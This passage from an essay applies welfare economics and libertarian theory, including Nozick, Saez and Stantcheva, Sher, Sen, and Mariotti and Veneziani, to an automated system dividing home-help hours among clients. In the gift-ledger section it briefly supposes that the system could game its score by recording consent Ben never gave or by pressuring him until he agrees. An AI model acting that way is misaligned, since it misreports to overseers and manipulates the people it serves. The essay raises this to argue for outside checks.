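| Idea of a fair share | Fair hours (Ana, Ben, Cleo) | Shortfall in A | Shortfall in B | Shortfall in C and D |
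|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3, 6, 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Libertarian | 2, 8, 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The experiment is modest evidence about fairness in general, since the participants were students at one school dividing money they had made minutes earlier. It also provides little evidence about whether libertarians are right, because they don't think Ben's title to his hours depends on how many people agree with it. The method is the useful part for a designer, because the formula separates what people consider fair from how much they care about fairness. Asking people only which division they prefer would mix the two.

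Economists have since applied the idea to whole countries. In *Measuring Unfair (In)equality*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2011) compared people's incomes in Norway with the incomes that would be fair, and summarised the gaps with a version of the Gini coefficient, the standard index of inequality. Such a measure can rate a very unequal country above a perfectly equal one if the inequality is fair.

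### A ledger for gifts

Like the distance, the shortfall in option E depends on whether the target includes Ben's gift. It is 6 without the gift and 0 if a ledger records that he gave four hours to Ana and two to Cleo.

When somebody transfers q hours with valid consent, the giver's entitlement in the ledger falls by q and the receiver's rises by q. Without valid consent, neither changes. The main difficulty is deciding whether consent is valid. If Ben agreed because the agency falsely told him that unused hours expire on Friday, his consent was based on a false statement. He may also have meant to give up only this week's hours, in which case the ledger needs an end date. And if he gave hours to Ana on the understanding that she would keep her regular carer, sending her a rota of unfamiliar carers breaks the terms of the gift.

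A system that keeps the ledger and scores better when the shortfall is low can easily cheat, much like the agency that could lower Ana's assessed need. It can record a gift that Ben never made, or keep asking him until he gives in. Someone outside the system should therefore confirm large gifts with the giver. The ledger should also record refusals, because agreement after nine refusals is weaker evidence of consent than agreement at the first request.

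### Why the target has to move

Nozick's example of Wilt Chamberlain and his million paying fans shows why a libertarian needs the ledger. Suppose justice requires holdings to fit a pattern, and they fit it before the season starts. The fans' payments to Chamberlain then break the pattern. To maintain it, the state must either forbid these payments, which Nozick calls "capitalist acts between consenting adults", or keep taking the money back.

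Scoring people by their shortfall from a fixed target repeats the mistake Nozick describes in his Wilt Chamberlain example. After a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play, each has 25 cents less than in the original distribution. The measure therefore counts a total loss of $250,000, though nobody has grounds for complaint. If a ledger updates the target after each ticket sale, the shortfall stays at 0.

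One reply is that the example assumes what it is meant to prove. The fans can hand over their money free of any later tax only if they owned it outright, and an egalitarian may have given them something less than full ownership. Chamberlain's fortune may also let him buy political influence or outbid people who never bought a ticket for houses, and those people did not consent to this. Nozick answers that third parties still have everything they had before. Their holdings are unchanged, but what those holdings can buy depends on how much other people have.

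Because the target moves, the score also cannot rank outcomes that people reach by fair steps. They all have a shortfall of 0, including A if Ben gives nothing away, E if he gives six hours away, and a version where he sells those hours to a neighbour who wants her dog walked. Minimising the shortfall alone therefore gives a system no reason to suggest the gift to Ben. The system needs another term, such as the share of need met, to choose among outcomes that all respect entitlement.

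### Bad titles and missing records

A historical title is valid only if the holdings it derives from were justly acquired. Suppose Ben bought four of his eight hours with money he once cheated out of Ana. On Nozick's account she is owed a correction, so the target becomes 6 hours for Ana, 4 for Ben and 2 for Cleo. Option A, which honours the contracts, now has a shortfall of 4 hours, all of it Ana's, while B and C have a shortfall of 2 each, so A goes from the best of these options to the worst.

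Usually nobody can be sure what happened. If p is the probability that Ben cheated Ana, the expected shortfalls are:

- A: 4p
- B: 4(1 − p) + 2p = 4 − 2p
- C: 6(1 − p) + 2p = 6 − 4p

A is best when p is below two thirds, and B is best when p is between two thirds and 1. So a system that is 80 percent sure of the fraud would give everyone four hours, even though neither version of the history supports that division. A court would instead decide whether the fraud happened and then enforce one set of titles. That is more faithful to the idea of a right, but it leads to a larger mistake when the court gets the facts wrong.

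Over several generations, even the probabilities are guesses, since land may have changed hands by conquest long before anyone kept a register. Nozick suggested a rough rule of thumb: organise society so that its worst-off group does as well as possible, on the assumption that victims of past injustice and their descendants are likely to be in that group. A designer who followed this rule would adopt something close to maximin, for libertarian reasons. Contracts are a reasonable starting point for a home-help agency with two years of invoices, but records become less informative the further back the relevant history goes.

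### Weights that rise with tax paid

The other approach comes from the theory of taxation, where the state takes people's property on the largest scale. Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, begin with welfare weights and never write down a welfare function. Person i earns zᵢ, pays tax Tᵢ and keeps cᵢ = zᵢ − Tᵢ. The weight gᵢ says how much society values one more dollar for that person. A small reform changes each person's tax by ΔTᵢ without changing total revenue, and it is desirable if

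g₁ΔT₁ + g₂ΔT₂ + … + gₙΔTₙ < 0

The weights can depend on almost anything. Utilitarian weights fall as consumption c rises, because an extra dollar does less for someone who already has plenty. Libertarian weights rise with taxes paid T. Saez and Stantcheva justify this either on the grounds that heavy taxpayers contribute more to society, or on the grounds that people are entitled to their income and become more deserving as the government takes it away.

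The effect is easiest to see when incomes are fixed, so that taxes don't change how much anyone works. If two people have different weights, moving a dollar from the lower weight to the higher one is an improvement. At the optimum, therefore, everyone's weight must be the same. The marginal tax rate T′, the share of an extra dollar of income that goes in tax, follows from this:

- Utilitarian weights depend only on c, so everyone must keep the same amount. Each extra dollar of income goes entirely in tax, and T′ = 1.
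- Libertarian weights depend only on T, so everyone must pay the same amount. An extra dollar of income adds nothing to the tax, and T′ = 0.
- Mixed weights fall as c − αT rises, where α says how much tax paid counts compared with income kept. Everyone must then have the same c − αT, which equals z − (1 + α)T. When z rises by a dollar, T must rise by 1/(1 + α) dollars, so T′ = 1/(1 + α).

The utilitarian result is more drastic than most people would accept, and one attraction of the mixed weights is that they give moderate rates without relying on the argument that high taxes discourage work. The libertarian result also needs care, because a marginal rate of 0 does not mean that nobody pays. It means that everyone pays the same amount, which is nothing if taxes only move money between citizens. If the government needed $10,000 a head for courts and police, someone earning $12,000 would owe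 as much as a millionaire. (The model leaves out public goods, so the question doesn't come up.)

### What the survey found

In December 2012, Saez and Stantcheva asked about 1,100 Americans, recruited online, which of two families most deserved a $1,000 tax break. In one question, both families kept $35,000, but one had earned $50,000 and paid $15,000 in tax while the other had earned $40,000 and paid $5,000. The model's pure utilitarian would call them equally deserving. Only 37 percent of respondents did, and 55 percent chose the family that had paid more. In another question, both families paid $10,000 in tax, but one earned $50,000 and the other $40,000. A pure libertarian would call them equally deserving, but 56 percent of respondents chose the poorer family. Respondents evidently cared about both how much tax a family had paid and how much income it had left.

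To estimate α, the researchers invented 35 families with incomes from $10,000 to $1 million and tax rates from 5 to 50 percent, and showed each respondent five random pairs. Their estimate of α is the effect of an extra dollar of tax on a family's chance of being chosen, divided by the effect of one dollar less in after-tax income.

| Sample | α | Implied marginal tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.37 | 73% |
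| Without families earning $1 million | 0.58 | 63% |
| Without families earning $500,000 or more | 0.65 | 61% |
| Liberal respondents | 0.17 | 85% |
| Conservative respondents | 0.77 | 57% |

Even the conservatives' answers imply a tax rate far above the libertarian rate of 0. These rates are calculated as if taxes didn't affect how much people work, so they are too high for a real tax system. The value of α also nearly doubles when the richest families are excluded, which suggests that a single straight-line formula fits people's views poorly.

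The survey has a more basic problem as a test of libertarianism. Someone who favours the heavily taxed family may think the state took what belonged to the family, or may be grateful for what the family contributed, and only the first is a view about property. Some other answers look more like judgements of merit. A libertarian has no reason to distinguish between two people who both earned $30,000, one by working 60 hours a week and the other by working 20, but 43 percent of respondents thought the one who worked longer deserved the tax break more, and 3 percent chose the other.

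The mixed rule can also divide the hours if the hours a person receives count as what they keep, and the hours they paid for but didn't receive count as the tax. With α at 0.37, Ben gets about 5.1 hours and Ana and Cleo get about 3.5 each, which is between equal shares and the contracts. The rule doesn't account for Ana's need, because it assumes that an hour is worth the same to everyone with the same number of hours. It also doesn't account for consent, because Ben's "tax" is 6 hours both in C, where the system takes them, and in E, where he gives them away. Weights based on the tax therefore still require the ledger to distinguish these cases.

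In one version, Saez and Stantcheva divide each person's income into a part they deserve and a part that is luck. This is another form of distance from entitlement, in which each person is entitled to their deserved income plus an average share of luck. Anyone left with less than that gets a weight of 1, and everyone else gets 0. If the government can tell the two parts apart, the best policy shares out the luck and leaves deserved income alone.

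When the government can't tell deserved income from luck, and people work less at higher tax rates, two quite different tax systems can both be acceptable under the method. If taxes are low, people work hard and most income is deserved, so low taxes seem fair. High taxes lead people to work less, which makes luck a larger share of the remaining income, so high taxes can seem fair too. Everyone may be better off under low taxes, but the method evaluates only small changes from a society's current system, so it can't be used to rank the two.

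### How libertarian weights go in a circle

Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, argues that comparisons between slightly different tax policies imply comparisons between very different ones, even if no one intends this. Suppose a government changes its tax policy gradually. If every step is an improvement according to the weights, they imply that the final policy is better than the first. If every step is neutral, they imply that the two policies are equally good.

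Whether these larger comparisons are consistent depends on a property that Sher calls structural utilitarianism. Weights have it if a person's weight never changes unless that person's well-being changes. In his model, where well-being is consumption minus the cost of working, he proves that weights with this property are exactly the ones that come from a welfare function of the form

W = F₁(U₁) + F₂(U₂) + … + Fₙ(Uₙ)

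Each function F converts one person's well-being into a contribution to the total. The contribution always rises with well-being, and F may depend on fixed facts about that person. All other weights produce a cycle, which is a series of policies that ends where it began even though each policy is at least as good as the one before and some are strictly better.

His example of a cycle uses libertarian weights. Half the people in a country were born on even dates and half on odd dates, and the tax may differ between the two groups. (The dates and dollar amounts are added here to make the algebra easier to follow.) Anyone taxed at 100 percent stops working, so they earn nothing and pay nothing. Anyone who instead owes a fixed $50,000, with no tax on earnings, works and earns $100,000. The effort is as bad for them as losing another $50,000, so the charge and the effort together cancel out their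 earnings. Both kinds of people therefore have a well-being of 0, though only the second kind pays any tax.

| Policy | Tax on each "even" person | Tax on each "odd" person | Well-being (even, odd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $50,000 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | $1 | $49,999 | −1, +1 |
| 3 | $50,001 | −$1 | −1, +1 |
| 4 | $50,000 | $0 | 0, 0 |

All four policies raise the same revenue. The libertarian weights compare them as follows:

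1. Policy 2 is better than policy 1. It moves a dollar from each even person to an odd person, and the odd people have paid far more tax, so their dollars count for more. (The model lets the consumption of people without income fall below zero.)
2. Policy 3 is exactly as good as policy 2. The government can swap the two groups' tax schedules gradually and adjust the fixed charges so that nobody gains or loses at any point. A sum of zeros is zero whatever the weights are.
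3. Policy 4 is better than policy 3. It cancels the one-dollar transfer, which now goes from people who pay a lot of tax to people who pay none.
4. Policy 1 is exactly as good as policy 4, for the same reason as in the second step.

So policy 1 is worse than policy 2, policy 2 equals policy 3, policy 3 is worse than policy 4, and policy 4 equals policy 1. No four numbers can be ordered this way. A system that followed the weights could cycle through the policies forever, scoring two of the four switches in each cycle as improvements.

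Libertarian weights fail because the tax a person pays can change while that person's well-being stays the same. Weights aimed at poverty fail in the same way if they depend only on consumption. Someone who works longer and spends more may rise above the poverty line, which lowers the weight, yet be no better off because of the extra effort. A designer can safely give Ben a larger weight for having paid for eight hours, since that is a fixed fact about him, but a weight that rises with the hours the system has taken from him is riskier because the system's own choices change it.

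### Can the method claim to be only local?

A defender can say that this asks too much of the method. Saez and Stantcheva present it as local and admit that it cannot rank several optima. A finance ministry deciding whether to change this year's tax slightly needs weights only for this year's tax, and it will never adopt four strange policies based on birthdays.

Sher has two answers. First, the ministry may find that its present tax is not optimal, and looking for a better one means judging more than one policy. Second, the method is supposed to explain why one person gets a higher weight than another. Once we know how the weights depend on tax paid or income kept, we can work them out for any policy, and it is fair to ask whether the results agree with one another. He compares this to recovering the shape of a hill, except for its overall height, from the slope at every point.

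The second answer seems decisive for an automated system. A person might judge one reform at a time and never commit to a formula, but a programmer has to write g as a function that gives weights at every policy the system could reach. The system may also take thousands of small steps where a ministry takes one a year. The defence is still reasonable for a single small reform, because positive weights never reject a change that makes everyone better off, and the cycle doesn't change that.

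The theorem also weakens the survey. Sher points out that if a respondent ranks tax policies consistently but doesn't think like a utilitarian, describing that person by libertarian weights must get at least one pair of policies wrong, because the weights produce a circular ranking. People may well be inconsistent about taxes, but a method for describing their views shouldn't require inconsistency.

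Sher's argument applies to methods that require a government to keep making things better, step by step, but lack a consistent ranking of better and worse. He does not claim that every sound moral view has to maximise something. Someone may instead judge policy by a set of principles and hold that certain acts are right or wrong whatever their results.

### Putting a price on taking

Even without the cycles, giving extra weight to people who are taxed would be an odd way to represent libertarianism. As Sher observes, someone who thinks taxation is like theft mainly believes that taking the money was wrong, or at least bad, and that people tolerate it for the sake of what taxes pay for. Giving the people taxed priority for the next dollar doesn't capture that belief. He sketches an alternative that counts the taking itself as bad and weighs it against people's welfare. This gives every option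 a score, so it can't produce cycles.

The entitlement shortfall can do this job in the hours example. Let μ be the cost of each hour that the system takes without consent:

F = (sum of the shares of need met) − μ × (hours taken without consent)

If the ledger shows the gift, E scores 2.75 whatever μ is, and it beats C and D at any positive μ. If Ben has made no gift, the choice is between A at 1.75, B at 2.5 − 4μ and C at 2.75 − 6μ. D scores the same as C here because the formula has no term for the carer. C wins while μ is below 1/8, B wins between 1/8 and 3/16, and A wins above 3/16.

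The thresholds depend on how much each hour benefits the person who gets it. The last two hours that C takes from Ben go to Ana, and each adds only 1/8 to the sum, so they are not worth taking when μ is above 1/8. If the system can choose any division in whole hours and μ is between 1/8 and 1/4, it takes only two hours from Ben and gives both to Cleo, for whom each is worth 1/4. This is arguably better than any of the listed options for someone who thinks property matters a good deal but not absolutely.

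A strict libertarian will object that any finite μ lets a large enough benefit to others outweigh Ben's rights, and will ask who chose the value of μ. People who want some redistribution have to accept some such trade-off, and stating it openly at least lets them argue about it. Another drawback, which follows from Kaplow and Shavell's theorem, is that a system that penalizes taking will sometimes leave everyone worse off than they could be. Sher accepts this and thinks the nature of libertarian values justifies it. His view is easier to accept when Ben has refused than when nobody could reach him to ask.

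## Adding liberty to a ranking of outcomes

A penalty on taking lets a system trade liberty against well-being. Economists have also tried a stricter approach, in which they state what a ranking must do to respect liberty and then look for rankings that do this and also meet conditions such as Pareto and anonymity.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts with matters that seem entirely private. If you like to sleep on your belly, society should let you, even if most people are nosy enough to think you must sleep on your back. Sen turned this idea into a very weak condition, and proved that no method of ranking outcomes can meet it together with two others:

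- Unrestricted domain (U): the method must work whatever preferences people have.
- Pareto principle (P): if everyone prefers x to y, then x ranks above y.
- Minimal liberalism (L): at least two people each have a pair of outcomes that they alone decide. Whichever of the two they prefer ranks higher, whatever anyone else wants.

Here P concerns what people prefer, and their preferences may include views about how others live.

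Econlib retells Sen's example, which involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. In outcome a, a man called Prude reads it. In b, a man called Lewd reads it, and in c nobody does. Prude likes c best, but would rather read the book himself than leave it to Lewd, so his order is c, a, b. Lewd would enjoy the book, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more, so his order is a, b, c. The three conditions then give:

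1. Whether Prude reads is Prude's business. He prefers c to a, so c ranks above a.
2. Whether Lewd reads is Lewd's business. He prefers b to c, so b ranks above c.
3. Both of them prefer a to b, so a ranks above b.

A welfare function would therefore need F(a) > F(b) > F(c) > F(a), which no numbers can satisfy. The proof does not rely on money or continuity, so Chang's way of avoiding Kaplow and Shavell's theorem does not work here. A system that compared the outcomes two at a time could keep switching between them forever, as it could with Sher's tax policies.

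The utilitarian sum never cycles, so it must break one of the conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lewd gains 4 from reading the book and 6 from Prude's reading it, while Prude loses 3 if he reads it and 5 if Lewd does. With c at 0, the totals are 3 for a and −1 for b, so the sum ranks a first, and Prude has to read a book he would rather throw away. If Lewd gained only 1 from Prude's reading and Prude lost only 1 from Lewd's, the totals would be −2 for a and 3 for b. The sum would then rank b first and a last, as L requires. It respects privacy as long as people's preferences about each other's private choices are weak enough.

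A designer could leave out these nosy preferences and count only how each man's own life goes. That removes the conflict, because Prude is then better off in b than in a. But it also leaves out preferences that seem more admirable, such as a daughter's wish that her mother get enough help. Sen thought liberty might depend less on rules for social choice than on people respecting each other's personal choices. He also concluded that someone with even mild liberal values may have to give up the Pareto principle.

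### Waivers, fixed choices and permitted moves

Sen's early critics accepted the proof but disputed L. Sen said in his reply to two of them, Hillinger and Lapham, that he had been afraid of arguments over definitions. Most later replies also deny that L describes what it is to have a right.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard argued in 1974 that L leaves out the power to waive a right. If Prude insists on c over a, Lewd can use his own right to replace c with b, which Prude likes even less than a. On Gibbard's proposal, a right lapses when using it could lead, through other people's rights or unanimous preferences, to an outcome its holder likes no better than the one they were trying to avoid. Prude's right therefore lapses. Lewd's doesn't, because he is trying to avoid c, his least preferred outcome. The ranking is then a, b, c, with no cycle.

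A system can work this out from preferences alone, which is convenient but worrying, because nobody has asked Prude. He may refuse on principle to bargain over what he reads, and a system that infers his waiver treats him much as option C treats Ben. Asking him is better, but then someone has to enforce the deal. Once Lewd has promised to leave the book alone, Prude would rather throw it away than read it, and checking that he reads it in his own home would be illiberal. The order of a and c also depends on whether Lewd is there to take the book, so an outcome has no fixed score.

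Nozick replied that rights limit the outcomes society can choose from, rather than ranking them. People exercise their rights, which fixes part of the world, and society ranks only what remains. Prude declines the book and Lewd takes it, which rules out a and c and leaves only b, even if society ranks a above b. In an AI system designed this way, people's own choices settle S before the system applies W, so the system has to wait for those choices and may have little left to do. Nozick's reply removes the cycle, but Prude and Lewd still end up with b when both would have preferred a, unless they voluntarily make a deal.

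Several economists and philosophers have taken this further by describing rights as permitted moves in a game. They include Peter Gärdenfors, Robert Sugden, and the team of Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura. A game form lists the players, the moves each may make, and the outcome

x = g(m₁, …, mₙ)

for every combination of moves. It contains no preferences. Ana has the right to choose her curtains if white and blue are both among her permitted moves and nobody may stop her from picking either. Others respect her right when they let her choose, even if she dislikes the result.

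The difference matters when one person's preference depends on another's choice. Suppose Ana wants her curtains to match Ben's, and Ben wants his to differ from hers. If each person decides the ranking of any two outcomes that differ only in that person's curtains, the ranking cycles even without the Pareto principle. Ben prefers to change his curtains when they match Ana's, and Ana prefers to change hers when they differ, so each of the four combinations of two colours ranks below another. In the game form, each person picks a colour, and both keep their rights even though one of them will dislike the result.

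A game form is a kind of procedural rule, so the system accepts whatever people choose, but the rules still influence the result. Suppose Prude gets the book first and can either pass it on or read it, after which nobody else can have it. He knows that Lewd would read it, so he reads it himself and the outcome is a. If Lewd gets the book first, he reads it and the outcome is b. Both arrangements let people make their own moves, but whoever sets the order decides the outcome. To choose between them, a designer needs some view about which outcomes are better. One liberal response, inspired by John Stuart Mill, uses the Pareto principle to choose the code of rights, then applies the principle only to choices people make in line with that code.

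| Approach | Who gets the book | What the system must know |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the Pareto principle | Lewd | Which pairs each person decides, and their preferences |
| Maximise the utilitarian sum | Prude, if the nosy preferences are strong | How strongly each person feels |
| Let rights lapse as Gibbard proposes | Prude | Everyone's rights and preferences |
| Let rights fix part of the world first | Lewd, unless the two make a deal | What people actually choose |
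| Treat rights as permitted moves | It depends on the order of moves | The rules, and who did what |

A different concept of freedom may not avoid the paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a "republican" account, on which people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them, even unused power. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, argues that this freedom is formally very similar to L and so faces a version of the same paradox.

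### The harm principle

L requires the ranking to distinguish Prude's reading from Lewd's, which a welfarist function cannot do if its only input is levels of well-being. The economists Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani looked for a liberal condition that such a function could meet. They were inspired by Mill's view that society may use power over someone against their will only to prevent harm to others.

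Mariotti and Veneziani (2009), in *‘Non-interference’ implies equality*, call their condition a principle of non-interference, and later papers call it the harm principle. Suppose society ranks one outcome above another, and then one person becomes worse off in both, without any effect on other people. If that person still does better in the outcome society favoured, society must go on favouring it. In symbols, let u ≻ v mean that u ranks above v, and let u′ and v′ be the same two outcomes after person i's loss:

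u′ᵢ < uᵢ and v′ᵢ < vᵢ, while u′ⱼ = uⱼ and v′ⱼ = vⱼ for everyone else

The harm principle requires that if u ≻ v and u′ᵢ > v′ᵢ, then u′ ≻ v′.

The utilitarian sum breaks this rule. For two people, Kim and Lee, (10, 2) means that Kim is at 10 and Lee is at 2. The sum ranks (10, 2) above (4, 7), by 12 to 11. Bad luck then lowers Kim from 10 to 6 in the first outcome and from 4 to 3 in the second. The sum now ranks (6, 2) below (3, 7), by 8 to 10, although Kim still prefers (6, 2). The Nash product can also break the rule. It ranks (10, 2) above (4, 4), by 20 to 16, but if Kim falls to 6 in the first outcome and 3.5 in the second, it ranks (6, 2) below (3.5, 4), by 12 to 14.

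A home-help system that maximises the sum of its clients' shares of need met could harm a client in the same way. Suppose it has two spare hours to give either to Ana, who needs 8 hours and has 4, or to a new client, Dora, who needs 10 and has 5. If Ana gets them, her share is 0.75 and Dora's is 0.5, a total of 1.25. If Dora gets them, Ana's share is 0.5 and Dora's is 0.7, a total of 1.2, so the system would give them to Ana. Now suppose Ana has a stroke and needs 16 hours. The shares become 0.375 and 0.5 if Ana gets the spare hours, a total of 0.875, and 0.25 and 0.7 if Dora does, a total of 0.95. The system would now give the hours to Dora, and Ana would miss out on help because she has become more ill. Leximin would give Ana the hours both before and after the stroke.

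Utilitarians can defend the switch between Kim and Lee. Kim's bad luck reduces what she has at stake in the choice from 6 units to 3, while Lee still has 5 at stake, so Lee now has more to lose. In Ana's case they could also blame the measure of well-being, since an hour of help may matter more to someone after a stroke than a share of need suggests. Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani (2014), in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle*, accept that a condition of this type ignores the size of gains and losses. They reply that it is meant to protect people from interference, and that comparing people's gains and losses is at best irrelevant to that.

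### Why the harm principle leads to leximin

Mariotti and Veneziani's main result in 2009 was that leximin is the only ranking that can compare any two outcomes, never cycles, and satisfies the harm principle, strong Pareto and anonymity. This is surprising because none of these conditions refers to equality.

A two-person example is enough to show how adding liberty to a ranking brings in equality. The argument below adapts one by François Maniquet that appears in Alcantud's *Liberal approaches to ranking infinite utility streams*. Suppose that a ranking put (1, 9) above (4, 6).

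1. By anonymity, (9, 1) is exactly as good as (1, 9), so (9, 1) also ranks above (4, 6).
2. Now let Kim alone lose, from 9 to 5 in one outcome and from 4 to 2 in the other. The outcomes become (5, 1) and (2, 6). Kim is still better off in (5, 1), so the harm principle requires society to rank it higher.
3. By anonymity, (2, 6) is exactly as good as (6, 2). Both people are better off in (6, 2) than in (5, 1), so by Pareto (2, 6) must rank above (5, 1). This contradicts step 2.

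So (4, 6) ranks at least as high as (1, 9). It must rank higher, because the same argument shows that (3, 5) is at least as good as (1, 9), and everyone is better off in (4, 6) than in (3, 5). The argument also works if Kim starts at 900 instead of 9. Any gain for the worse-off person therefore outweighs any loss for the better-off person, as long as the better-off person stays ahead. The economist Peter Hammond had shown in the 1970s that a condition of this kind, together with strong Pareto and anonymity, gives leximin.

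The argument relies heavily on anonymity, because steps 1 and 3 both swap Kim and Lee. Without it, the other conditions allow a ranking that maximises Kim's well-being and uses Lee's only to break ties. Lombardi and Veneziani (2009) make this point and call the role of anonymity pivotal in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle*, an earlier paper with the same title as the 2014 one.

### Protecting gains as well

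People may also want protection when they have good luck. Mariotti and Veneziani's full principle of non-interference covers gains as well as losses. When only one person's welfare changes, society may become indifferent between the two outcomes, but it may not reverse its ranking against that person. Leximin violates this principle. It ranks (2, 3) above (1, 9), but if Kim alone moves up, from 2 to 6 in the first outcome and from 1 to 5 in the second, it ranks (6, 3) below (5, 9), although Kim prefers (6, 3).

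Mariotti and Veneziani (2013) prove in *On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements* that only dictatorships satisfy both the full principle and weak Pareto. A dictatorship ranks one outcome above another whenever one particular person is better off in it, whatever happens to everyone else. Under any other ranking that satisfies weak Pareto, some people who ask society to leave them alone because nobody else is affected must therefore lose out.

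The numbers from the leximin argument show why an anonymous ranking cannot work. Suppose (4, 6) ranked above (1, 9). By anonymity, (6, 4) would too. Let Kim alone gain, from 6 to 8 and from 1 to 5, which gives (8, 4) and (5, 9). Kim prefers (8, 4), so society must not rank (5, 9) above it. But (5, 9) is exactly as good as (9, 5), where both people are better off than in (8, 4). So (1, 9) must be at least as good as (4, 6). The argument about losses showed the reverse, so the two must be equally good. The same steps make (3, 5) exactly as good as (1, 9), and therefore as good as (4, 6), where everyone is better off. That violates even weak Pareto. (Alcantud shows that the dictatorship result no longer holds when there are infinitely many generations, but a home-help agency has a finite list of clients.)

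Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani avoid the dictator by weakening the original harm principle and protecting people only after losses. Their weak harm principle applies when u ≻ v and Kim's loss leaves her better off in u′ than in v′. Society may then be indifferent between u′ and v′, but must not rank v′ higher.

The weaker wording answers an objection to the 2009 theorem. Maniquet's original argument shows that the harm principle and anonymity imply Hammond's condition even without Pareto, so the liberal premise may have been egalitarian all along. The weak version and anonymity do not imply Hammond's condition. For example, a rule that counts how many people reach a decent standard of living, set at 1/2, satisfies both conditions but ranks (1, 0), where one person has nothing, above (1/3, 1/4). If strong Pareto is added, however, leximin is again the only ranking that satisfies all the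 conditions.

Replacing strong Pareto with weak Pareto and continuity gives maximin. A continuous welfare function can therefore satisfy both a liberal condition and weak Pareto, despite Kaplow and Shavell's theorem. This is possible because the weak harm principle refers only to well-being levels, so the function stays welfarist.

The full principle also causes problems outside this setting. Mariotti and Veneziani state it for changes in people's situations in *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference* (2017), and find that any social decision rule that respects unanimity and a general principle of non-interference must be dictatorial. So moving away from rankings of well-being levels doesn't seem to be enough to make full non-interference workable.

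### Does liberty imply equality?

In an article for LSE Business Review, Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani argue that anyone who accepts non-interference, unanimity and anonymity must also accept egalitarian redistribution, including progressive taxes and a welfare state. They say libertarians who dislike this conclusion must either give up unanimity or reconsider the place of Mill's principle in their thinking.

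One reader of the article objected that it leaves out negative freedom, or freedom from interference by others. Lombardi and colleagues say that they want to capture exactly this freedom. The hours example seems to support the objection, because leximin satisfies the harm principle but cannot distinguish C, where the system takes Ben's hours, from E, where he gives them away. Few libertarians would say that such a rule protects Ben from interference.

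The harm principle cannot help Ben, because it too compares only levels of well-being. It would treat Kim's loss the same way whether it came from a fall, carelessness or theft. The LSE article also explains that the principle does not require society to adopt a flat tax, only to keep one if society had already chosen it and the unlucky person still prefers it. The principle therefore does not protect someone whose interests society never favoured.

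Anonymity is also hard for a libertarian to accept. Here it stops the ranking from favouring Ana or Ben because of what each has earned or paid for, and a libertarian thinks such facts can matter a great deal. This goes further than the rule that laws should not name individuals, which libertarians like. A libertarian can therefore reject the proof at its first step without giving up Mill or unanimity.

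The choice to protect people only after losses also needs a defence. Lombardi and colleagues think losses are the most intuitive case, since switching the ranking against someone who has just suffered a loss looks like punishment. But switching it against someone who has just done well looks like a penalty on success, which libertarians oppose at least as much. Lombardi and Veneziani show that protecting people only after gains leads to leximax, the rule that gives priority to the best-off person. So the liberal premise implies either equality or extreme inequality, depending on which changes it covers.

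The LSE article's own example, which asks readers to imagine breaking a leg for reasons unrelated to tax policy, fits yet another version. If the broken leg lowers Kim's welfare by 2 units under either tax, (10, 2) and (4, 7) become (8, 2) and (2, 7), and the outcome Kim prefers still has the higher utilitarian sum, 10 to 9. An equal loss in both outcomes never changes the order of their sums. Alcantud reports a theorem by Mariotti and Veneziani that builds on this. If a ranking satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity, and never switches to opposing a person's preference after that person gains or loses the same amount in both outcomes, it must agree with the utilitarian sum wherever the sums differ.

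| Changes after which society must not turn against a person | Ranking that results |
|---|---|
| Any loss | Leximin |
| Any gain | Leximax |
| An equal loss or gain in both outcomes | The utilitarian sum, except perhaps in ties |
| Any loss or any gain | A dictatorship |

The first three rows assume strong Pareto and anonymity, while the last assumes only weak Pareto. Other restrictions lead to rankings like the Nash product, which keeps the same order when Kim's level falls by the same percentage in both outcomes. With so many versions to choose from, a designer could defend almost any standard welfare function as the liberal one.

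The LSE article also says that switching against someone who has had a loss punishes them without benefiting anyone else. That is true of some switches, but in the case of Kim and Lee, moving from (6, 2) to (3, 7) raises Lee from 2 to 7. Although Kim's bad luck affects only Kim, society's choice about what to do next affects both of them. Mill's principle was about conduct that concerns only the person who acts, so it does not apply to dividing benefits between two people.

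None of this affects the theorems, which are sound and useful to a designer who has already chosen an anonymous welfarist function. The harm principle gives that designer a simple test, which is to lower one client's well-being in two options, leave everyone else's unchanged, and see whether the system drops the option that the client still prefers. If it does, as with Ana after her stroke, someone should check whether the other client's greater gain is a good enough reason, or whether the measure gives too little weight to helping people who are very ill.

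## Measuring freedom by the options people have

The harm principle depends only on levels of well-being, so it does not distinguish Ben's gift from the seizure of his hours. A designer can instead score freedom directly, using what people could have chosen as well as what they end up with. The simplest such score is the number of options each person has.

### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus, meaning sets of options from which a person picks one, by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

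- Indifference between no-choice situations: all menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
- Strict monotonicity: a menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Each sounds reasonable, but together they leave only what Pattanaik and Xu call the "naive principle" of counting the options. A short argument with four options, a, b, c and d, shows why:

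1. By the first axiom, {a} equals {c}. Adding b to both makes {a, b} equal to {b, c}.
2. Likewise {b} equals {d}, and adding c to both makes {b, c} equal to {c, d}. So {a, b} equals {c, d}, although they have nothing in common.
3. By the second axiom, {a, b} beats {a}. Adding c to both means that {a, b, c} beats {a, c}, so three options beat two. The same steps work for longer menus.

The result does not depend on how good the options are. If Ana can choose among three carers who would all bully her, she counts as freer than if she can choose between two kind ones. One can reply that the bullying affects her well-being, not her freedom, but then a designer who maximises freedom alone will sometimes give her the choice among bullies.

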